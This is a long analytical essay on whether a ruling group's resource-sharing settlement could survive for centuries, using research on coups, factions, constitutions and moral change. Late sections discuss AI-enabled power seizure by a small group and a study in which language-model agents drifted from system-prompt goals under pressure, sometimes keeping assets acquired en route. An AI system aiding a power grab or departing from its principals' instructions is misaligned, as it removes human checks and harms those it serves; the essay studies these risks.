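In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik collected data on all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This excludes leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or hereditary succession. He could establish what happened in 303 cases.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
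|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him (coup) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 qualifies. World dominance would protect a controlling group from foreign states and largely from crowds, but these removed only 78 of the 303 leaders. Coups and assassins removed the rest, about three-quarters, and world dominance would not prevent either.

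The threat of a coup is also the main check on a dictator, because no court can make him share power with his allies as he promised. Svolik explains how a dictator can escape this check. The dictator starts as first among equals and takes a little more power than his allies agreed to. They may let it pass because they are unsure whether a rebellion would succeed, and each power grab they allow leaves them less able to resist the next. Eventually they can no longer threaten him. Svolik calls such a leader an established autocrat, as opposed to a contested one. Svolik had already modelled this distinction in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009). Established autocrats seldom fall to their inner circle. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

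Svolik thinks few leaders become established autocrats. That would be less reassuring over several centuries, because more leaders could try. If it takes five power grabs, and each has a 30% chance of provoking a successful coup, a leader who tries has about a 17% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one leader succeeds is 60% if five in a row try, and 84% if ten do.

The allies may also wait for one another to act. Suppose each ally would gain five times as much from stopping a power grab as they would lose by objecting, and one objection is enough. In the standard model of this problem, the volunteer's dilemma, each ally objects with some probability. The chance that nobody objects is 4% with two allies, 13% with five and 18% with twenty. A large ruling council may therefore be worse than a small one at stopping an ambitious leader, even though its members could more easily defeat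 him together.

Historians disagree about how completely even Stalin escaped dependence on his allies. Svolik cites work that credits him with limitless power over Soviet officials after the purges of the 1930s. Egorov and Sonin cite Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk, whose study of his last decade describes him as having to build temporary coalitions before he could act. If Gorlizki and Khlevniuk are right, allies may keep some influence over a leader they cannot remove.

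Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model how an ally decides whether to rebel. If he stays loyal, he receives $b$ when the leader survives and nothing when the leader falls. If he joins a challenger, he receives $\theta$ when the rebellion succeeds and $\theta - r$ when it fails, where $r$ is the punishment. The rebellion succeeds only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of the allies join. Nobody knows exactly how attractive the others find the challenger's offer, so an ally who is on the fence treats every level of support as equally likely and gives the rebellion a probability $\rho$ of failing. He therefore joins if

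$$\theta > \rho\,(b + r)$$

Suppose half the allies must join, and $b$ and $r$ are both 10. The challenger then has to offer more than 10, or more than 15 if the leader doubles what he pays. Both need something extra to give away, so a leader facing a serious challenge has as much reason as the challenger to take from the recipients' shares.

Boix and Svolik also explain why dictators set up councils and legislatures that limit them. In a bad year there may be nothing to share, and allies who cannot see the accounts may suspect the leader of cheating and rebel needlessly. Regular meetings under known rules reduce that suspicion. But the rules restrain a leader only while his allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and he will abandon them when power shifts far enough in his favour. Boix and Svolik found that two rough measures of such shifts, dependence on a few exports and the end of the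 Cold War, had the predicted effects on whether dictatorships had legislatures.

In Roger Myerson's *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), a leader accepts limits on his power because his lieutenants would otherwise not trust him to reward them, and they support him only while he observes those limits. The founders could write the recipients' shares into the same limits, so that a leader who took the shares would also alarm his lieutenants. Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations matter much when the stakes are so high, and think allies look mainly at who holds the power. They are probably right about a leader who is already dominant, but a rule that everyone recognises could still decide the outcome while the two sides are evenly matched.

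### Protection that rests on fear of the next expulsion

A weak faction can survive among stronger ones even if nobody likes it and promises aren't binding, as Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, any set of factions with more than half of the total strength can permanently expel the others, and the survivors divide everything in proportion to their strength.

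If three factions have strengths 3, 4 and 5, any two of them could expel the third. But if 4 and 5 expelled 3, faction 5 would hold a majority of the remaining strength and would then expel 4. Faction 4 can foresee this, so it refuses to help expel 3. The same reasoning applies to the weaker member of every pair, so all three factions stay.

If the strongest faction grows from 5 to 8 while the other two stay at 3 and 4, it outweighs them combined, so it expels both and rules alone. The weakest faction loses its protection even though nobody has become more hostile to it.

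If the weakest faction is the one that defends the recipients, their shares depend on the same fear. The balance could tip quite fast. If the strongest faction grows by 3% a year and the others by 1%, it becomes stronger than the others combined after about 17 years. A new faction can also upset the balance. If one with strength 2 joins the original three, which have strengths 3, 4 and 5, then 2, 4 and 5 can expel 3 and be stable afterwards, because none of them outweighs the other two. Other expulsions are possible, including that of the strongest faction, but the four can't all stay.

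A group can be unstable even when its members are equally strong. Egorov and Sonin report that when members are almost equally strong, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable. A council of nine would therefore expel two members. If those two were the recipients' friends, the settlement would lose its defenders even though no one had voted against it.

The three economists use the model to explain what happened after Stalin died in 1953. They assign a strength of 3 to Khrushchev, 4 to Georgy Malenkov, 5 to Nikolai Bulganin, 10 to Lavrentiy Beria and 20 to Stalin. While Stalin was alive, the other four together could have removed him, but Beria would have been the next to go, so he had no reason to help. After Stalin's death, the three weakest together outweighed Beria and removed him. In the model, the remaining three form a stable group, but Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955 and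 Bulganin lost it in 1958, both to Khrushchev's advantage. The numbers are illustrative, and the actual balance of power shifted too quickly for the factions to rely on it.

The founders could try to create this kind of fear by encouraging each faction to form ties with a different community. Any two factions might then hesitate to take the share of the community tied to the third, because the weaker of the two would expect its own community to lose its share next. But this too would stop working once one faction outweighed the rest.

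In 2012 the same economists showed why a group may refuse a reform that everyone would welcome if it stopped there. Suppose a ruling faction gets 5 a year under current arrangements. It would get 8 if it gave an independent tribunal the final say over the recipients' rights, because rival factions would feel safer and cooperate more. But the tribunal, once it has that power, would go on to abolish the ruling faction's privileges and leave it with 2 a year. If next year counts $\beta$ times as much as this year, the faction should accept the tribunal only if

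$$8(1-\beta) + 2\beta > 5$$

which means that $\beta$ must be below one half. An impatient faction accepts the tribunal and a patient one refuses it, although both sides would gain if it could stop at the first step. Rulers who expect to live for centuries would probably be very patient, so the founders may find it easier to set up such a tribunal before anybody's power is secure.

The same caution can protect the recipients. Some members might want to abolish only the pleasure-seeking community's share. But they may leave it alone if they care about the religious community's share and expect that abolishing the first would make it easier to abolish the second.

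### China's two-term limit

China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. The limit was part of Deng Xiaoping's effort to prevent another leader from ruling for life as Mao had. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each left the presidency after two terms. Svolik's 2012 book gives China as an example of regular, institutionalised leadership change, with party and government bodies that met on schedule and followed formal rules.

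Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012 and president in 2013. An anti-corruption campaign punished more than a million officials, including powerful rivals, and he tightened his control of the armed forces by reorganising them. In March 2018 the National People's Congress removed the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. Xi began a third term as president in 2023.

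Officials said that the change brought the presidency into line with the posts of party leader and military chief, which had no formal term limits. That is true, and the presidency was never the main source of power. Deng dominated China without ever being president. The case is therefore weaker evidence about written rules. But by custom, the party leadership had also come to change hands after about ten years, and Xi broke that custom when he took a third term as party leader in 2022.

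The order of events fits Boix and Svolik's theory. Xi first weakened the people who might have stopped him, then removed the rule. Everyone could see him do it, so more transparency would not have helped. A two-term limit on the controlling group's leader might likewise last for decades while the leader's colleagues could enforce it, then disappear once they could not. The founders should watch for changes in who commands the forces and who can dismiss whom, since these would probably come before any change to the written rules.

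### Loyal AI in place of soldiers and officials

Every leader discussed so far needed other people to carry out his orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped using force against protesters, and within days Nicolae Ceaușescu was arrested and executed. Barbara Geddes argues in *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) that professional officers can make a dictator share power because they can credibly promise to support him if he does and oust him if he doesn't.

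AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials could remove that leverage. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without it. Loyal AI would also protect a ruler already in power because, as Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out, it would not join a coup.

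If a plot needs fifty human helpers and each has a 90% chance of going along, the chance that all fifty do is about 0.5%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chance is 73%. So AI makes a coup much harder for officers who command only human soldiers, and much easier for the few people who can change the AI's instructions.

In Boix and Svolik's model, a leader's allies can lose the power to replace him while he still needs them. Suppose ruling takes 60% of the group's power. A leader with 30% needs allies who hold another 30%, and those allies and the people outside his coalition together hold 70%, enough to replace him. Once he has more than 40%, everyone else combined holds less than 60% and can't replace him, though he still needs allies to rule. Above 60%, he needs no allies. If AI forces loyal to the leader gradually raised his share, his allies would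 lose the ability to replace him well before he stopped sharing resources with them, and they might not notice until it was too late.

A leader who no longer needed allies would have no reason to give them the recipients' shares in exchange for support. But members of the group who wanted to defend the recipients could no longer restrain him, and they were the recipients' only protection within the group. So the recipients' fate would depend much more on what one person wanted.

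Suppose competition between factions creates a 1% chance each year that the settlement ends. It then has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. Now suppose instead that one person takes control through AI, with an even chance of being someone who would keep the settlement, and that the yearly risk under such a person is 0.1%. The chances are then 45% and 30%. On these invented numbers, one-person control is worse for the recipients for about the first 77 years and better after that. If the chance of a friendly ruler is only one in five, the figures fall to 18% and 12%, and under a hostile ruler the recipients would have little hope of getting anything back. Founders who care about the recipients shouldn't gamble on a friendly ruler if they can keep several factions in balance instead.

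### Dividing command

A group could keep a balance by giving different factions control of different forces, so that no leader can act alone. Rulers often share power to keep the support of people they need (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023, *Authoritarian Power Sharing*). The main drawback, which Paine has also studied, is that posts with real power make rivals better able to overthrow the ruler. If three factions each commanded a third of the group's AI forces, they could check one another or fight.

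AI forces would also make the balance harder to keep. A faction can't quickly raise a large human army in secret, but it might copy AI soldiers as fast as it can build machines for them to run. In the earlier example of factions with strengths 3, 4 and 5, if the strongest doubled its forces every year while the others stayed the same, it would outweigh the other two combined after about six months. The factions would need to agree on limits to the number of AI soldiers and let every faction place inspectors in every factory.

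Another option is to give several independent bodies a veto over any change to the recipients' shares. Suppose each body has a 20% chance of approving a harmful change and an 80% chance of approving a good one. With three bodies, a harmful proposal passes 0.8% of the time, but if somebody makes one every year for a century, there is a 55% chance that at least one passes. With five bodies, that chance falls to about 3%, but a good proposal passes only about a third of the time, compared with about half with three bodies.

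Poland shows how bad deadlock can become. Any deputy in its parliament could end a session and cancel everything the session had decided. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use the veto, and between 1772 and 1795 Poland's neighbours divided the country among themselves. A controlling group would have no such neighbours, so it could withstand more deadlock than Poland. But a leader could use a long deadlock as an excuse to take emergency powers, and many members might welcome it.

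Deadlock needn't harm the recipients if their shares, unlike the Huguenots' military rights, continue without renewal. If the founders' terms automatically assign each community 10% of every newly reached star system, a deadlocked council can't take those shares away. But it also couldn't correct any mistake in the terms.

Rotating the top office gives each leader less time to accumulate power, but a strong enough faction can stop the rotation. After Josip Broz Tito died in 1980, Yugoslavia had a presidency of eight members, one for each republic and autonomous province, who took turns in the chair for a year. This worked until May 1991, when the Croatian member, Stjepan Mesić, was due to take over. By then allies of Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, held four of the eight seats, and they blocked Mesić. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence the next month, and war followed.

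From the 1190s, Genoa restrained its rival clans by hiring a podestà, a nobleman from elsewhere who governed for a year with his own soldiers and then left. Avner Greif, whose work on the office Egorov and Sonin cite, argues that the podestà was strong enough to help a clan if another attacked it but too weak to take over the city. Sergei Guriev and Sonin are less optimistic about such appointments in general, arguing that rival oligarchs will usually prefer a weak leader because they fear that one strong enough to restrain them would also take their property.

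A world-ruling group could not hire from another city, but it could appoint someone from one of the recipient communities, who would have no faction inside the group. The factions would have to give him real forces and trust him to leave at the end of his term. Such trust may be easiest among the founders. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion are unusually durable because their leaders had to rely on one another during years of fighting, which makes their later promises to share power credible. The founders' successors would have the same offices and vetoes without that shared experience.

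## Changes of belief among people who still hold power

Offices and vetoes let people who disagree restrain one another, so they do little to protect the recipients if everyone who holds them comes to think that the recipients have too much. This could happen without a coup or a hostile heir, because the founders' reasons for sharing depended partly on their situation, and their successors' situation will be different.

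### Reasons that expire

The founders may have wanted insurance against losing. In the earlier example, where two powers contested 10,000 units and each cared about the logarithm of what it got, both did far better from an equal split than from an even gamble. Forethought's essay on early agreements measures the joint gain from such a deal as the share of all resources left after each side receives what its gamble is worth to it. That share is 98% at even odds, but falls to 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, 37% at 95% and 9% at 99%.

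With the same numbers, a side has a selfish reason to give up 30% only while

$$10{,}000^{p} < 7{,}000$$

which stops being true once its chance of winning, $p$, passes about 96%. For a ruler born a century after the victory, $p$ is 1. He pays every year for insurance against a contest that ended before his birth.

A ruler who fears his colleagues might have a new reason to keep the settlement as insurance. If his rivals expelled him from the group, he would have 1 unit without the settlement and one community's 1,000 units with it. If he stays in power, he has 7,000 units under the settlement and 10,000 if he cancels it. On the same logarithmic scale, he should keep the settlement if he thinks the chance of expulsion is above about 5%. But this holds only if his rivals would honour the settlement too, and a secure ruler would put the chance much lower.

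Moral doubt is a better reason, because winning doesn't remove it. Suppose a ruler gives his own moral view a probability $c$ of being right and one alternative a probability $1-c$, and that under either view the value of resources grows with their logarithm. If he keeps a fraction $x$ for his own view, the expected value is

$$c \ln x + (1-c)\ln(1-x)$$

which is highest when $x = c$. Someone with 60% credence in his own view therefore reserves 40% for the alternative, and a successor with 95% credence reserves 5%. The founders' division fits this rule if they gave their own view a 70% chance of being right and each community's view 10%. A community would fall below half of its promised share once the rulers' credence in its view dropped below 5%, even if they felt no hostility towards it.

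The result depends heavily on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of resources. The table shows how much a ruler would reserve for the alternative under that assumption, and how much if value grew with the square root of resources or in direct proportion to them.

| Credence in own view | Logarithm | Square root | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
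| 95% | 5% | 0.3% | 0% |

If value is proportional to resources, a ruler who thinks his own view is even slightly more likely to be right than others keeps everything. Growing wealth may push rulers in that direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that people who become rich enough will spend most of their resources on whichever of their preferences is slowest to run into diminishing returns. If that preference is altruistic, even weak goodwill would eventually determine most of the group's spending. But it could also be a wish for more galaxies or more shrines to oneself. They point out that billionaires currently give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year, which weakly suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people generous.

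The founders' other two reasons were moral trade and fairness. The gains from trade last as long as the communities own something the group wants, but a ruler who can take it has no need to trade. Concern for fairness may fade faster. The founders might have been ashamed of how they came to power, but their grandchildren, who had no part in it, could easily come to see the 30% as a gift rather than something they owe.

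Inherited principles sometimes outlast the circumstances that produced them. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that the American founders' liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. But millions of voters could defend those values, and many of these voters benefited from them personally.

### Breaking a promise without changing one's mind

A ruler can have good reason to break a promise even if his goals haven't changed since he made it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, known as time inconsistency, in 1977. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce beforehand but no longer the best to follow when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened. One of their examples is patents. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention. Once a new drug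 exists, the public would gain if anybody could copy it, so the government would do better, on that occasion, to cancel the patent.

The founders may have offered the settlement to make a rival disarm. If so, a founder who signed it could break it as soon as the rival disarmed, without being irrational or having changed values. Preserving the founders' values is therefore enough to preserve the settlement only if those values include keeping one's word when there is nothing to gain from it.

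Governments mostly honour patents because they want more inventions. More generally, patient parties who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to keep their promises, because cheating usually brings one gain followed by a long loss of cooperation. But a group that seized the recipients' shares would benefit for as long as it held them. Suppose trade with the three communities is worth 5% of total output to the group each year, and their shares produce 30%. By seizing the shares, the group would gain 30% and lose 5% every year, so however patient it was, it would gain more by breaking its promise than by keeping it.

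### How opinion moves inside a ruling group

New members can change a group's opinion even if no existing member changes their mind. Suppose members of the governing body serve for 40 years, with equal numbers joining each year. Among the founding members, 90% support the settlement, and support among each year's recruits is one percentage point lower than among the previous year's. After 60 years, half of the body opposes the settlement.

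Opinion can also change much faster than that. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% in 2022, too large a change to have come only from older people dying and younger people reaching adulthood. That shift favoured a minority, but opinion could presumably turn against one just as quickly.

Sometimes rulers adopt a new creed that leaves less room for doubt. In 313 the emperors Constantine and Licinius granted everyone in the Roman Empire the freedom to follow the religion of their choice. Constantine favoured Christianity, and almost all his successors were Christians. In 382 the emperor Gratian withdrew public money from Rome's pagan cults and removed the altar of Victory from the Senate house. Two years later the pagan senator Symmachus asked for both to be restored, arguing that people cannot reach so great a mystery by a single road. This was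 an argument from moral uncertainty, which the Christian court no longer felt. Bishop Ambrose of Milan replied that Christians knew from God what pagans could only guess at, and the court refused. By the end of 392, 79 years after the grant of religious freedom, Theodosius had banned pagan worship.

Power can also change the beliefs of the weaker side. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the Mormon Church, under heavy pressure from the American government, gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The controlling group would face no such pressure, but it could put pressure on the recipients. If it harassed the religious community into dropping a ritual, the worshippers' grandchildren might sincerely consent to a ban on it. The recipients' consent is good evidence of an endorsed revision only if the group hasn't spent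 decades producing that consent.

New technology is likely to drive the group and the recipients further apart. While medicine is poor, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of desires both want cures for disease. With much better technology, each can pursue exactly what he cares about, and the pleasure-seeker's ideal may become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires in it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If each takes steps in random directions, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart.

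The founders thought the pleasure-seeking community was mistaken, but they could imagine enjoying what it wanted. Later rulers might look at its star systems and see nothing they recognise as a life. Disgust would then give them a reason to interfere, and disgust is sometimes justified. The East India Company had a policy of not interfering with the religions of its Indian subjects, but in 1829 its governor-general, William Bentinck, banned sati (the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres) in Bengal. Orthodox Hindus appealed to the Privy Council in London and lost in 1832.

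Almost everybody now thinks Bentinck was right, and the Bengali reformer Ram Mohan Roy had campaigned against the practice for years. The founders would surely want to allow a decision like his. They could permit intervention when a practice seriously harms members of a community who cannot refuse or leave. That would give later rulers much less scope than a clause about decency, although they could still argue about who is able to refuse.

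Judges who sincerely want to follow a founding text can also change how it is understood. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that racially segregated railway carriages were compatible with the constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and in 1954 it held that segregated schools were not. The wording had not changed, but the judges of 1954 had a different understanding of what segregation did to people. Later interpreters of the settlement could just as sincerely conclude that "freedom to use" never covered what the recipients were doing.

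### Drift without competition

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long life would make values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, though people keep changing what it does, and it gradually stops working well.

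Hanson is especially worried about cultural drift, meaning changes in a culture that do nothing to help it survive. When the world had many small peasant cultures, those with damaging habits tended to shrink or disappear. Today a few rich, peaceful cultures change quickly and rarely die out, so there is much less to stop them from drifting. In *Our Big Oops*, he imagines a fast-growing minority replacing the dominant culture, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. He expects the newcomers to become rich and peaceful and then drift as well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which examines how AI could erode human influence over society, likewise describes competition between communities as an imperfect check on the most destructive ideas.

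A controlling group would have no competitors, so nothing outside it would correct its mistakes. But competition wouldn't necessarily help the recipients, since a group struggling against rivals might cut a 30% commitment early on. Without competition, the group could become either more or less committed to the settlement.

Wandering alone is less dangerous than it sounds. Suppose support for the settlement starts $d$ points above the level at which the group would cancel it, and each year moves up or down at random by about $\sigma$ points. The chance that it has never fallen to that level after $t$ years is approximately

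$$S(t) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $d = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, the settlement has a 68% chance of lasting a century and a 35% chance of lasting five. The hazard eventually falls with time, as it does for constitutions.

If support also falls by an average of a twentieth of a point a year, a slight bias against the recipients, the chances drop to 51% and 9%. These inputs are invented, but the results suggest that over centuries a small, steady pressure, such as the temptation to take the 30%, could matter more than large swings in opinion.

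MacAskill's book favours a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which a safe civilisation debates what is good before doing anything irreversible. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far. He also fears that any central power strong enough to protect such a debate, or to limit competition between cultures, could itself lock in everyone's values. Such a power already exists under the settlement, so the founders should be careful about giving any official body the job of improving the recipients' values as well as the group's own.

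### Rulers who hear no objections

MacAskill worries that a dictator would reflect less than other people. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people feel pressure to defend their views against opposing arguments. A dictator doesn't feel that pressure and can avoid hearing arguments he dislikes.

A little filtering of arguments could make a doubtful ruler confident. Suppose he starts with 70% credence in his own view, or odds of 7 to 3, and hears three arguments for it. He thinks each argument is twice as likely to exist if the view is right as if it is wrong, so each one doubles the odds. They rise to 56 to 3, a credence of about 95%. If his advisers have withheld three equally good arguments for the other side and he doesn't allow for that, he will reserve 5% for other views instead of 30%, without having made any obvious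 mistake.

AI advisers could make this better or worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians today usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. A ruler could choose his AI systems in the same way. Forethought's essay on moral diversity estimates that most of the benefit of having powerful people challenge one another comes from increasing their number from one to between ten and a hundred. This works only if they hold different views and spend time together, instead of retreating to their own friends and AIs that flatter them, so a council of nine old colleagues might provide little of the benefit.

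Past tyrants feared being overthrown, and their frightened subordinates lied to them. A ruler whom nobody could depose, and who had an honest and highly capable AI adviser, would have neither problem. He could consider criticism calmly for centuries and be generous without noticing any loss. This hopeful view seems plausible for a founder who is humane to begin with and asks for criticism. It is less convincing for whoever wins a later struggle for power, since MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

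### When a change of belief is an improvement

The founders will have been wrong about some things, and a settlement that nobody could alter would preserve their errors along with their promise to share. The framers of the US constitution protected the slave trade by forbidding any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred later amendments from giving it the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Many of its supporters, like the founders of the settlement, hoped to keep the peace by reassuring the other side that a bargain would last.

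The settlement could contain an injustice of the same kind. The pleasure-seeking community may create minds that never agreed to live the way it intends, and the founders may have set aside nothing for them. Later rulers who came to care about those minds would improve on the founders.

People disagree about whether reflection generally leads to improvement. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill called the abolition of slavery, feminism and democracy huge gains that the world could have lost. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether a long reflection would then be dangerous, since a lucky civilisation that keeps changing might regress to the mean. MacAskill answered that moral progress isn't generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe.

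But MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons for caution in *Convergence and Compromise*. People judge the past by values that history gave them, so history would probably look like progress to them whichever way it had gone. Some things have arguably become much worse. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900, and they now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. Mistreated groups also won many past gains for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes, which farmed animals can't use.

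The recipients can persuade and protest, but a strike would achieve nothing because the group doesn't need their labour. One of the main causes of past moral progress would therefore be much weaker in their case. For this reason, the founders could let the group enlarge the recipients' shares and freedoms on its own authority but require the recipients' consent to any reduction. New beneficiaries would then receive shares from the group's 70%, unless the existing communities agreed to contribute. An overgenerous mistake would be hard to undo, but the group could bear the loss.

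### Whether the dead may bind the living

A successor might say that the founders had no right to commit him. Thomas Jefferson made the classic case for this view in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, which MacAskill quotes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. Jefferson wrote that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", and that every constitution and law therefore naturally expires after 19 years. He took the figure from mortality tables, which suggested that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. After that, the majority that had agreed to a law would no longer exist. He applied the same principle to land that earlier generations had given forever to churches, hospitals and colleges.

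Madison replied in February 1790 that a government that regularly came up for renewal would lose the respect that age brings, and might lapse altogether if people couldn't agree on a successor. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and those who wanted to restore the old rights would fight those who wanted to change them. He added that the living inherit improvements the dead made, and can fairly inherit the debts that paid for them. He also thought that people tacitly consent to a law when they leave it in place. Without that assumption, even majority rule would fail, because each new member of society would first have to agree to it.

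Madison's point about debts fits the settlement well if a rival laid down its arms in return for the promise. The successors inherited the peace and power that the founders gained from the bargain, so they have a weak claim to keep both while refusing to share as promised. If the founders gave the shares away after they had already won, Madison's point puts the successors under less obligation.

Jefferson's principle also helps a successor less than it first seems to, because the recipient communities belong to the living generation too. If the founders' death cancels the communities' title to 30%, it also cancels the group's title to 70%, and the living would have to divide everything again. Jefferson's argument doesn't justify cancelling only the communities' shares, so a ruler who does that is relying on his power.

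Jefferson argued that a law should expire after 19 years, because by then half the adults alive when it was made would have died, and one generation can't bind the next. If people lived longer and only one adult in a thousand died each year, half of them would still be alive after 693 years. A ruler who had signed the settlement himself couldn't use this argument to abandon it.

### Rules for changing the terms

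If support for the settlement falls steadily, requiring a large majority to cancel it only delays cancellation. In the earlier example, where each year's recruits are one point less supportive than the last, a simple majority can cancel the settlement after 60 years, and a three-quarters majority can do so after 85.

Delay protects better against passing moods than against lasting changes in attitude. Suppose each 20-year period has an independent 10% chance of producing a hostile majority. If a single vote can cancel the settlement, its chance of lasting five centuries is 7%. If cancellation needs votes in two successive periods, the chance is 80%. But attitudes tend to persist. If a hostile period has a 70% chance of being followed by another, the chance under the two-vote rule falls to about 18%. Both two-vote figures assume that rulers respect the rule, and Elkins and colleagues found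 that constitutions that are hard to amend tend to be short-lived because leaders discard them.

Some constitutions put certain principles beyond amendment. Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, forbids amendments that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy or the division of the country into states. Its drafters remembered that in March 1933 the German parliament had used the two-thirds majority required for constitutional amendments to give Hitler's government the power to make laws.

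Somebody still has to interpret the article. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without giving the targets access to the courts. In the article's first seventy years, the court never struck down an amendment for violating it. Article 146 also allows for the German people to adopt a new constitution one day, so the protected principles are not strictly permanent.

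An unamendable clause could still help the recipients a little. A ruler who wanted their shares could not quietly amend the settlement, and would have to repudiate it in public or persuade its interpreters to misread it. The founders should keep such a clause short. It might protect the size of the shares and the need for the recipients' consent, while leaving definitions and procedures open to correction.

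In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless somebody reauthorises them. The period could also be a fixed amount of computation, which would make sense if AI systems did a century's worth of thinking in a year. His example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and those came into force four years later.

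He thinks temporary commitments are most attractive where nobody yet knows the right answer, and he counts the use of space resources among those cases. For the settlement, though, the default matters most, because if the communities' shares lapse unless renewed, a hostile ruler can end them by doing nothing. Forethought's essay on early agreements adds that parties may race for a stronger bargaining position as an agreement nears its end, which is a race the recipients could not win.

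The founders could instead make the shares permanent and the restrictions on them temporary. For instance, a limit on what the pleasure-seeking community may build would end after 20 years unless both the ruling group and the community renewed it. The group would then have to keep justifying its interference, and a rule based on one generation's disgust would not bind the next by default. But a community could refuse to renew a limit that protects other people, so the founders would have to make a few restrictions permanent, such as those on weapons.

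## Drift in AI systems that decide on the group's behalf

Rulers who want to keep the settlement could still lose it if the AI systems that run it for them change. A group that governed many star systems could not review every dispute over a share or a trade, so AI delegates would settle most of them. A delegate has some advantages over a human official, since it doesn't need to reward supporters or choose an heir. But its rulings could slowly depart from what the founders meant, and rulers who rely on it to interpret the promise might not notice.

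The evidence so far comes from language models, which are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text, and which can act as agents when developers give them tools. A model that decides on the group's behalf could drift in three ways. It could lose track of its instructions during a long task, change as it learns or rewrites itself, or pass a fault to its successor when it helps train or instruct the next model.

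### During a long task

A language model works from its context, all the text it has in front of it. The context starts with standing instructions, called a system prompt, and grows with every message and action. After months of work, the instructions may be a tiny fraction of the context.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Over 30 simulated quarters, the researchers sent it news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, though they never instructed it to switch. They measured drift as

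$$\text{drift} = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

where $\phi_b$ is the fraction of the available money that the agent invests in line with its goal when nobody pressures it, and $\phi_e$ is the fraction under pressure. An agent that goes from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, average scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt also told the agent to pursue only that goal and ignore the other. All four agents drifted to some degree, but the best, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

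In another version, the agents first had to pursue the opposite goal as a means to their real one, then switch back. The longer this phase lasted, the more they drifted afterward. The researchers also counted an agent as drifting if it switched back but kept the shares it had bought in the meantime. A delegate might make the same mistake after a crisis. If the rulers had it divert a community's power stations for ten years, it might stop taking more when the crisis ended but never return the ones it had taken.

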